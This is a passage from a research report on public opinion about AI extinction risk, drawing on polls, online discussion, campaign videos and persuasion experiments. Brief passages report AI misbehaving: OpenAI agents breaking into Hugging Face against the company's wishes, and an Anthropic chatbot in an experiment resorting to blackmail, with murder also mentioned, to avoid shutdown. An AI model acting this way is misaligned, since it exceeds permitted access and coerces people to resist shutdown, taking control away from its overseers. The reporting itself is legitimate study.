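| Echelon Insights | June | Biggest issue facing the country, from a list | 1% |
| Puck | July | The same | 2% |
| New York Times/Siena | October | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
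| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Most important problem facing the US | 3% |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure is one point above July's, a difference that chance or the change of pollster could explain. The New York Times/Siena figure is lower even though it includes data centres. Voters in that poll had to name AI without seeing it on a list, and the question was about their vote, which leaves out anyone who considers AI a serious problem but thinks neither party will solve it. If the September warnings made AI a top issue for more people, the increase was a few percentage points at most.

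A low ranking doesn't mean that AI is irrelevant to voters. In the New York Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI got less than 1% but ranked above crime, gun policy and racism. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which left only a minority to name anything else. Someone who considers AI the third most serious problem in the country doesn't appear in any of these figures.

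### Extinction among the other worries about AI

When people talk about AI in their own words, they mostly raise more immediate problems than extinction. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in the spring. A third of them were concerned but had mixed feelings, and their most common worries were the lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation.

The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Annenberg found in early 2026 that 49% of adults opposed building new data centres in their area and 21% supported it. Engagious reported widespread concern about AI's effect on children's education and development, even among people who didn't think using AI had made them less intelligent.

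Loss of control ranks higher in some surveys. Just Capital (2026), a non-profit that studies what the public wants from companies, asked Americans who supported a pause in AI development what they most wanted it to address. Privacy and data security came first with 21%, but "AI safety, the risk of losing control, or AI causing harm" had 20%, twice the share for job losses. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other surveys, since a pause would give developers time to test models but would not bring back anyone's job. The safety category is also broad enough to include a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

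When Quinnipiac University's September poll made people choose, 52% were still more worried about harm done by humans using AI, and 33% about harm done by autonomous AI agents. The 33% is a large share for an idea that most people knew only from films until recently. The 52% probably includes many who fear both, since most Americans told CBS News that month that they worried about AI acting on its own. Greater worry about humans is understandable, since everyone has heard of terrorists and fraudsters. Some of the 52% may also have been thinking of governments or of the AI companies themselves. People who fear that AI executives have too much power are unlikely to want AI companies to protect them from terrorists using AI.

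### Sharing the fear, distrusting the speaker

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in them and another 29% had "not so much", a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot. But 73% of the same sample were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, a fear that AI leaders have voiced. Since the two groups add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents share that fear and don't trust those leaders.

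People can, without contradiction, accept a chief executive's warning of extinction from AI and reject the plan that usually accompanies it, in which the company keeps building the technology. They may accept the warning because they heard it from Geoffrey Hinton or because a chatbot unnerved them. Believing it can even lower trust, because an executive who sincerely expects a catastrophe and carries on is more alarming than one who is only advertising. Vice President JD Vance made this objection in September when he told developers that if they were building Frankenstein, they should stop before asking the government for regulation.

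Much of the distrust has little to do with extinction. Gallup found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so the answers reflect a general suspicion that AI developers would face even if they had never issued warnings.

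One poll asked whether the warnings are honest, and 60% of the electorate and 65% of swing voters thought that AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). If those voters resemble the adults Quinnipiac surveyed, at least 34% of Americans believe the executives about the danger but have little or no trust in them. The common charge that the warnings are marketing therefore seems to be a minority view, at least as an explanation of everything the executives say.

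The figure shows that most voters don't dismiss the executives as liars, but not that 60% believe them about extinction. The article doesn't name the pollster or list the other possible answers. The answer these voters chose also combines two claims, that the executives are honest and that the dangers are real. It doesn't fit people who think Amodei is sincere but wrong, or who think the danger is real but that he exaggerates it to sell shares. "Real dangers" could also mean unemployment or hacking.

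### What people want done

Distrust of the companies is consistent with Americans' support for regulation. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

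The 30% who chose "stop" were asking for a conditional pause, so they may not support a permanent ban on superintelligence. CBS News likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. In Just Capital's survey, 72% supported pausing or slowing so that developers could evaluate each release more carefully.

Support for slowing AI development is lower when the question mentions a drawback. Hashim and colleagues report that 60% of voters wanted to slow down for safety "even if that means China gets ahead of us". Quinnipiac's combined total for stopping and slowing was 17 points higher, although the two polls differ in other ways. In Just Capital's survey, 40% of Americans said that losing technological or military dominance would be a major problem if development paused. Many people evidently take the race with China seriously but do not agree with President Trump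 that it rules out a slowdown.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports similar results from an Associated Press-NORC poll in October. In the poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. Roughly three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China. Most adults (67%) disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

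Most people with an opinion already thought AI was moving too fast in the spring, so the September warnings probably don't explain most of the 64%. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people about the pace of AI, and 57% said it was too fast. Blue Rose let people say they weren't sure, and 15% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 67% said "too fast" in March and 65% did in October. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) cites another poll, published the week after Coxon resigned, in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. The polls used different samples and wording, which could hide a small change, but they show no sign of a large one.

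The longest record shows the same pattern over an earlier period. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned or more excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) puts the share who were more concerned at 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. That share jumped to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, through three years of warnings, resignations and better models. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period. The latest reading is from June 2026, before Coxon's post.

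These policy preferences are poor evidence that people fear extinction, because people who don't fear it also hold them. A quarter of Quinnipiac's sample said they were not concerned about human survival. Since 86% of the whole sample wanted independent standards, at least four in ten of those unconcerned people must have wanted them too. In Annenberg's survey, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans and 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive effect on the country. Engagious found that focus-group participants supported all six safety policies it described, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

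A politician can win support for testing AI models without persuading anyone that AI might kill them. A harder measure, such as halting the training of larger models for years, might require that belief, because people would have to give up much more. In the focus groups, conservatives accepted particular rules more readily than "more regulation" as a principle, while some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or the government to enforce them badly.

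### Using AI, voting and protesting

People who worry about AI still use it. By August 2026, 72% of Americans had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024, and 27% used AI every day, according to Rutgers. Half of Americans said they were worried about AI, and daily users were almost exactly as worried as everyone else. According to Just Capital, 78% of daily users wanted to pause or slow development, a slightly higher share than in the general public.

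The share of people who have ever tried AI can only rise unless the population changes, so it exaggerates how quickly people are adopting AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about recent use and found a decline. In February and March, 22% of adults had used AI almost every day and 16% never. In June and July, near-daily use was down to 16% and non-use was up to 21%. Two readings are too few to establish a trend, and the summer holidays may have contributed, but the results are a reason to doubt that use is rising everywhere.

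Using AI is weak evidence that a person's fear of extinction is insincere. One person giving up chatbots would not measurably reduce the risk of extinction, and that person might fall behind at work. In a Rutgers survey, nearly a third of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. People who worry about climate change still drive to work for similar reasons.

Voting is easier than giving up a useful tool, and AI was a visible subject in the midterm elections of November 2026. Hashim and colleagues noted that technology and AI ranked sixth by spending among the topics of Democratic campaign advertising, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. But most of the campaigning they described was about data centres, electricity bills, jobs and corruption.

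Democrats won both houses of Congress, and observers disagreed about how much the issue of AI had helped them. Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. The issue polls support Hashim's view, since so few voters named AI. But they may understate AI's influence, because a voter who blames a data centre for an electricity bill would probably answer "the economy".

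Voters expressed their clearest opposition on data centres, passing more than 30 ballot measures to restrict them. These votes are weak evidence of concern about extinction, because they were about buildings that need planning permission and that residents can stop, and no ballot offered a choice about superintelligence.

Campaign money gives a rough idea of how politicians expected voters to react. Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), it received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. It then lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered, while funds that supported safety rules did well. But Democrats won almost everywhere that night, so the safety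 funds may have done well partly because they chose candidates who would have won anyway. Brockman's donation also gives people who distrust OpenAI's requests for regulation a specific example to cite.

Brad Carson, who leads a network of safety funds, argues that a few voters who care intensely can matter more than many who are mildly concerned, as has happened with guns and abortion. The Argument's figures suggest that about 2% of voters both expect extinction and rank AI as a top issue. That would be enough to swing a close race if they all voted the same way, but at present they have no particular party to vote for.

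Protest has taken several forms, and much of it isn't about extinction either. In May 2026 students booed a graduation speaker in Florida who had called AI the next industrial revolution. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) linked the booing to fears about jobs, electricity prices, inequality and the environment. That autumn a small group stood outside New York's City Hall with signs calling for restrictions when the city council held a hearing on AI safety.

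The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, Rutgers found. AI leaders were already facing personal attacks in April 2026, when OpenAI's policy chief asked the industry to use calmer language. Polls can't predict or explain such attacks. Roughly 100 million American adults, or 38%, are very concerned about human survival, so even a hundred attackers would be one in a million of them. Linking an attack to fear of extinction requires evidence about the attacker, such as messages or court testimony, because the attacker might instead hate an AI company over a lost job or a data centre next door.

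### Other countries

Americans were among the most pessimistic about AI in the 32-country survey used in Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026). They were the most likely to think that AI would make their country's economy worse, and were more pessimistic than most about disinformation and the job market. Like Americans, people in Canada, Australia and Britain were more nervous and less excited about AI than people in other countries. But American workers were less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally.

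Being able to read the developers' warnings in the original might help to explain the nervousness in English-speaking countries, but the same pattern appeared in Ipsos's 2025 survey, well before the warnings of September 2026, and these countries have much else in common. Ipsos blames a wider distrust, at least in the United States, where many people think the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". American workers have also benefited less from AI so far, or have noticed less benefit. Half said it had saved them time at work, compared with an average of 62% across the 32 countries.

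Ipsos writes that many Americans see AI as a risk to humanity, but its comparisons between countries are about jobs, the economy, disinformation and general mood. People can be nervous about AI because of unemployment without thinking about extinction, or be excited about its economic promise and still think it might end in disaster. Even YouGov, which has asked about extinction in both Britain and the United States, worded its questions differently in each country, so the answers don't show which country is more afraid.

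## What people say in their own words: survey answers, online discussion and popular culture

Polls with fixed answers can show how many people reject a warning about AI, but not why. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults to read the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) one-sentence statement on extinction, choose how far they agreed with it and briefly explain their answer. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* groups the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

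| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | One respondent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "Any such risk is years, decades, if not a century off" |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
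| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "there is no way a computer is intelligent enough" |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | "how it could possibly achieve it without a physical body" |

Many of those who put other priorities first objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, though some of them agreed that AI was a problem. Naming those two dangers in the statement encouraged this answer, so the 36% would probably have been lower with different wording. Someone who rejects the comparison may still want AI regulated.

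Among people who objected to the statement, 43.3% of those under about 30 mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people. Many people named climate change. That spring, YouGov found that young adults were more worried than older ones about AI ending humanity, so young people who rejected the statement may have been worried about AI but more worried about the climate.

### Which objections have aged badly

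Events since 2023 have weakened some of these reasons. One respondent thought AI was far from dangerous because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't take dictation reliably. Another thought it was "just taking information and rewriting it". Since then, Claude Mythos has found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The agents didn't need bodies to do this. OpenAI had not wanted them to do it, which counts against one respondent's claim that AI "will only do as programed".

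These events weaken four of the objectors' reasons: that AI is not a threat yet, that humans will stay in control, that AI isn't capable, and that it has no body. At most 36% of the objectors gave any of these reasons, so at least 64% gave none of them. People who considered nuclear war more urgent can still think so, although AI should rank higher among their concerns now that the danger is closer. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so it doesn't refute people who doubted that AI would cause extinction. Better models have also made the benefits of AI easier to see.

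Refuting a stated reason may not change anyone's mind. Rethink Priorities warned that people may come up with reasons after reacting, and the Siri user might have found another objection if Siri had worked.

The reported themes do not include the suspicion that AI companies spread fear to sell their products. Rethink Priorities listed even a reason that only two people gave, so it would probably have listed this one if more than a couple of people had given it. But the question, as published, quotes the statement without naming its signatories, and many respondents may not have known that AI executives had signed it. The answers therefore can't show how people react to a warning they know comes from a company. They do show that people have many reasons to reject an extinction warning that don't involve distrust of the speaker. A company could not answer any of the objections in the table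 by proving that it was sincere.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, described hearing similar doubts from friends and family. Some said that people always predict catastrophe from new technology and it never happens. Others asked why a machine with no desires would turn malicious. Hearing that experts were worried persuaded some of them but not others. Wilson concluded that the sceptics failed to understand the risks more than they disagreed about them. That may be true of someone who thinks a machine must hate people to harm them, but not of someone who understands the argument and still puts climate change first.

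Experts also disagree mainly about what will happen and what causes what. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show popular in the technology industry. It found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Yann LeCun, for example, argued that people would develop countermeasures step by step, as they have for earlier technologies. Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody can guarantee control of a system that keeps changing itself, and that there would be no second chance after a mistake. Both assumed that extinction would be unacceptable.

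A survey respondent who writes "not yet" is making a forecast, as these experts are, and evidence could in principle settle it. One who puts climate change first is also judging what matters most, and new evidence about AI might not change that judgement.

### Where superintelligence ranks among people's worries

Superintelligence ranked 13th of 16 worries about AI in Clearer Thinking's October 2025 study of 403 Americans. As Travis M. explains in *What's scaring people about AI?*, the researchers collected the worries by searching the internet for fears people had expressed. Participants read a description of each worry and rated their concern from 0 to 4. They read that superintelligence "could mean the end of all life on earth", yet it ranked just below people secretly passing off AI's work as their own. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

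Superintelligence ranked low, but participants' average rating of it was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned". Apart from the suffering of AI systems, which came last, the concerns below the top three had such similar ratings that another sample might have produced a different order. The average also doesn't show whether everyone was mildly uneasy or a minority was terrified.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, also found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. The foundation wants people to worry more about this risk, so it had no obvious reason to understate their concern.

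In Clearer Thinking's study, demographic traits were poor predictors of how worried people were about superintelligence. Only spirituality had a noticeable link, with a correlation of 0.20, so it accounts for about 4% of the differences in worry between people (0.20 squared). How much participants said they knew about AI made no detectable difference.

These results are hard to reconcile with the wide age gap that YouGov found in 2023. The difference may be partly due to who took part. Clearer Thinking recruited through an online platform, and only one of its 403 participants claimed to know nothing about AI. Its sample therefore probably included few of the older people who avoid the technology and who worried least in YouGov's poll.

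Participants worried more about AI's effects on society (55% were highly concerned) than about its effects on their own lives (35%). Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. Reading about all 16 dangers didn't raise their overall concern, perhaps because most participants had already heard of them.

### What people write under videos

YouTube commenters use their own words, but the video sets the subject. In *Identifying the Public's Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmoud, Kumar and Spyropoulou (2025) analysed 21,817 comments on 44 popular videos about AI from December 2022 to February 2024. The videos came from established sources such as the BBC, Bloomberg and TED, and some featured Sam Altman or Geoffrey Hinton. Two researchers coded the comments independently and found six main themes: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, jobs, misinformation,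 privacy, AI's lack of creativity or soul, and the hope that AI would solve great problems.

The existential theme covered much more than extinction. One commenter thought machines would realise humans were a threat and try to wipe them out, as in *The Terminator*. Another feared that developers would "destroy the beauty of humanity", and a third feared that people would replace God with AI, which "would make AI the antichrist". Others worried about weapons or Chinese surveillance. A pollster might record all of them as concerned about AI threatening humanity, but only the first clearly expects it to kill everyone.

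The comments sound more angry than frightened. Software that labels emotions classified 23% of them as angry, 17% as disgusted and only 9% as fearful. These figures cover all the comments, most of which may have nothing to do with extinction, but they fit the way many people wrote about the companies. One complained of having no vote on a "handful" of people making humans obsolete, and another asked why OpenAI was "hell-bent on destroying all jobs" when it could be curing cancer. These commenters suspect the companies' motives, but they accuse the companies of greed and recklessness rather than of faking fear.

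Automatic sentiment and emotion labels may be unreliable. The same study rated 70% of the comments negative, yet found joy to be the most common single emotion, at 28%. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) is a case study of the discussion around an open letter on AI. The researchers could see the conversation changing as they read it, but sentiment software didn't register the change, so they counted the words "risk", "danger" and "harm" instead.

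Mahmoud and colleagues also removed comments of fewer than 50 characters, which made up nearly a third of the English comments. This removed spam but must also have removed many one-line jokes, so the study can't show how much of the audience responded with mockery.

Extinction gets less attention in short videos than in the news. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* analysed about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from 2026, which had more than 2 billion views in total. The researchers searched for words linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, transcribed the videos and used language models to sort them, checking samples by hand. Pro-AI videos outnumbered hostile ones by about three to one, and most were memes, career advice or demonstrations of creative tools. Weighted by views, existential risk made up 8% of the hostile content, compared with 22% for the theft of artists' work and 19%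 for deepfakes and misinformation.

If hostile videos drew about a quarter of all views, videos about existential risk drew about 2%, or some 40 million. Many of the most popular videos on the subject showed Hinton or another well-known figure explaining the danger, but one TikTok user warned that AI "can be very demonic". The examples include a clip about Mythos but nothing about Jacob Coxon, so the researchers may have collected the videos before his post in September.

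The three-to-one ratio is weak evidence that people are happy with AI. A reader of the article objected that watching a video doesn't mean endorsing it, because people also watch things they hate and platforms show them videos they never asked for. Someone can post a clip of dancing AI pandas and still think AI might end humanity.

### Programmers, safety forums and everyone else

Suspicion that the warnings are a sales tactic is easier to find among people who follow the industry closely. It recurred in Hacker News threads about Anthropic's models in April and June 2026, although some users pushed back. In *Godfather of AI*, a thread about an interview with Hinton on a forum for users of the Elixir programming language, one person considered whether governments might be stirring up fear so that they could offer a solution, but couldn't see how governments would benefit from fear of AI. These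 threads are only examples, so they can't be used to estimate how many programmers are suspicious.

Some academics share the suspicion. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) compares fear of AI to a moral panic, in which the public comes to see some group or thing as a far greater threat than it is. In a classic moral panic, respectable society turns on outsiders, but the paper argues that the AI industry's own elites cultivate this alarm and use it as a weapon. Like the broader marketing theory, this fits some company publications better than it fits the YouTube comments, where people feared AI for their own reasons, including religion and films.

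On forums devoted to AI safety, many people take the danger as given and argue about how to persuade everyone else. Examples include Wilson's post and the discussion of YouGov's wording, in which people worried about AI questioned a poll whose results supported their view. Not every forum with a technical membership is like this. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated superintelligence, with Nous Research, a group that calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company" and belongs to a network of people who want AI to advance faster.

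The communities also differ greatly in size. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) describes a collection of Reddit posts that includes 3,434 from r/ControlProblem, a forum about keeping AI under human control. It includes about 23 times as many (77,729) from r/singularity, where people follow the approach of superhuman AI and many look forward to it. A journalist looking for "what Reddit thinks" could get a very different answer from each forum.

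Safety specialists' jargon makes it harder for them to reach outsiders. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who now runs a non-profit that studies how AI can evade control, told an audience of video creators that terms such as "recursive self-improvement" mean nothing to most people. He practised on strangers in bars and airports, and found they wanted to hear more when he said, "I think we might all die." People outside these circles can still arrive at similar arguments. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) found chatbot users comparing humanity's future to that of livestock and doubting that systems "far smarter than us" would keep serving human interests. One user cited GPT-4's success in hiring a human. This is probably the story from OpenAI's system card, which left out how much people had helped the model. It suggests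 that a developer's account can add to public fear long after critics have pointed out its flaws.

People in all these groups call for AI to be slowed or stopped, but they ask for different things. Wilson wants enough political pressure to delay human-level AI until researchers can show that it is safe. The YouTube commenters more often asked for regulation in general terms, such as AI "limited by Design". Fatalism also varies. One commenter imagined AI researchers living under an AI oppressor "with no way out for humanity", while a respondent in the Rethink Priorities survey said AI's future was inevitable and gave that as a reason to dwell less on "doom and gloom".

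People were arguing about how fast AI should be developed before the developers issued their best-known warnings. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, used software to find recurring topics in 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts and 371,312 newspaper articles. They also interviewed 44 people who worked with AI, 13 of them twice, in 2021 and 2023. They found three main debates: whether to slow down or speed up, how people should build AI, and whether it is a tool or something like a mind. The tweets end on 20 April 2023, nearly six weeks before the one-sentence statement, so they don't include reactions to it.

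### Jokes, a book and a film

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the comedy writer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter about a science-fiction author who invents the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale, and a technology company that proudly announces it has built the Torment Nexus from the novel. People now use the name for any product whose makers seem to have missed the point of a warning. Blechman treats the danger as real and mocks the company, unlike a survey respondent who mocks the fear itself by saying that worriers watch too many films. Vice President JD Vance made much the same point as Blechman in his remark about Frankenstein.

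People also joke about or criticise developers' attempts to deal with the danger. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, Chris Egusa told listeners to a podcast from the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that he had good news for anyone who wanted "to get paid $555,000 to stop the AI apocalypse". The joke works whether or not the listener believes in the apocalypse. On another KQED programme, Alex Hanna, a critic of the industry, objected to taking the question of p(doom) seriously, describing how Senator Chuck Schumer had asked the guests at a forum in late 2023 for theirs and calling it "very weird".

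John Oliver's satirical television segment on chatbots drew more than 2.5 million views in under two days, according to Alice's *What thousands of YouTube comments can teach us about AI anxiety*. Alice sorted 5,328 of the comments by what people were anxious about and concluded that AI systems need strong guardrails to win users' trust. Alice sells such guardrails, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The segment was about chatbots that people already use, so its popularity doesn't show that viewers fear extinction.

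Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their prediction of human extinction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares has also argued this in person, including at a Harvard event where *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience. The book became part of a dispute about violence in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. An online account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among those who blamed the incendiary language of "doomers". The post doesn't establish that the book led to the attack, and Lehane works for a company that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

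The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from superhuman AI, featured Ladish prominently and had 5.8 million views on YouTube when The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on it. The view count does not measure how many people saw the film or what they thought of it.

### Videos that campaigners pay for

Campaign groups pay for some of the warnings about AI that people see online. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular programme SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 video projects and, according to its application form, planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced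 creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society.

The number of videos about extinction partly reflects campaigners' spending, so it isn't a reliable measure of spontaneous public fear. Paid videos can still be accurate, and some of these covered milder subjects, such as how fast AI is improving. The industry's allies also spend heavily on promoting their views. Not all the creators share the fear. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

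Platforms also reward strong emotion. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in Anthropic's paper, and the video then drew 10 million views. It might have become popular anyway, but seeing a result like this gives creators a reason to choose more frightening words.

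Commenters are a small part of the audience. The most-watched video in Mahmoud and colleagues' study had 6.4 million views, and none of the 44 videos had more than 6,958 comments, so that video had at most about one comment for every 920 views. Viewers who didn't comment may have agreed, disagreed or stopped paying attention.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to new chatbots, acknowledges that AI may have written or helped write some of the posts and that the researchers could not reliably identify them. Reddit's AI forums also attract enthusiasts and early adopters, so even the posts that people wrote themselves may not reflect what most chatbot users think.

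## Experiments on what extinction warnings do to opinion

Few researchers have run controlled experiments on extinction warnings, although such experiments are the best way to find out whether a warning changes anyone's mind. The rest of the evidence comes from before-and-after surveys with no comparison group, and from tests that campaigners ran to choose their messages.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

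The largest experiments test the accusation that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All 10,800 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

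The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one about AI as a catastrophic threat, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much reading about extinction changed the average rating.

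| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

These effects are small. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one step on the five-point scale while the rest stay where they were. Some of the changes may also be due to chance, because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, only the two rises in the top row and February's rise of 0.18 remained significant.

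The only result that favours the distraction claim is from May, when the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the usual significance threshold after the correction. In June, with a larger sample, the same rating rose slightly. The published p-value implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect therefore remains possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely, at least among Americans. In February, by contrast, people who read about extinction came to think AI more capable of causing present harms too.

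The main weakness is that the distraction claim is about limited attention, but ratings let people give every danger a nine without choosing between them. In the first two experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank AI's dangers and offered them a petition, but the article's test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings. Participants also answered right after reading five headlines, which is a poor imitation of three years of news.

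Gilardi told the University of Zurich's press office that people are "much more worried about present risks" than about future catastrophes (*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*). The June ratings support a narrower claim, that people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them. People rated the impact of the two about equally, and none of the three ratings measured how worried they were.

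The experiments also don't measure effects on institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that they count against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which a frightened individual stops caring about anything else, but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### Which messages people say would move them

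*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random. They chose which message would do the most, and which the least, to make them take a step such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

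A message scores well if people often pick it as the best of the four and seldom as the worst. A score of zero means they picked it about equally often as each. Jobs came first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's summary overstates the results by saying this was true "across all demographics". Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

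Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. A third works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the fourth for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They share the fear of catastrophe, so they had no wish to find that it makes a poor campaign message. But Seismic had already concluded from its own survey that June that jobs and relationships were the promising themes, so it had reason to welcome a test that confirmed this strategy.

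The test can't show that extinction messages fail, because people were choosing between messages and something had to come last. If a message about extinction would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition, and messages on every other theme would persuade 40, extinction would rank last, but a campaign that used it would still collect 30 signatures. The scores also measure what people think would move them, and nobody in the test had to sign anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and thought it was up to them to retrain, so the winning theme may produce less action than its score suggests.

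Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One odd message about AI as a therapist pulled down the mental-health average, which was about zero without it. Three better-written messages about extinction might have scored higher. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, one of the two ways developers say AI could kill enormous numbers of people, scored fairly well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People may resist the idea of mass death less than the idea of a machine causing it by itself.

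Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, measured action more directly in a British trial. It randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

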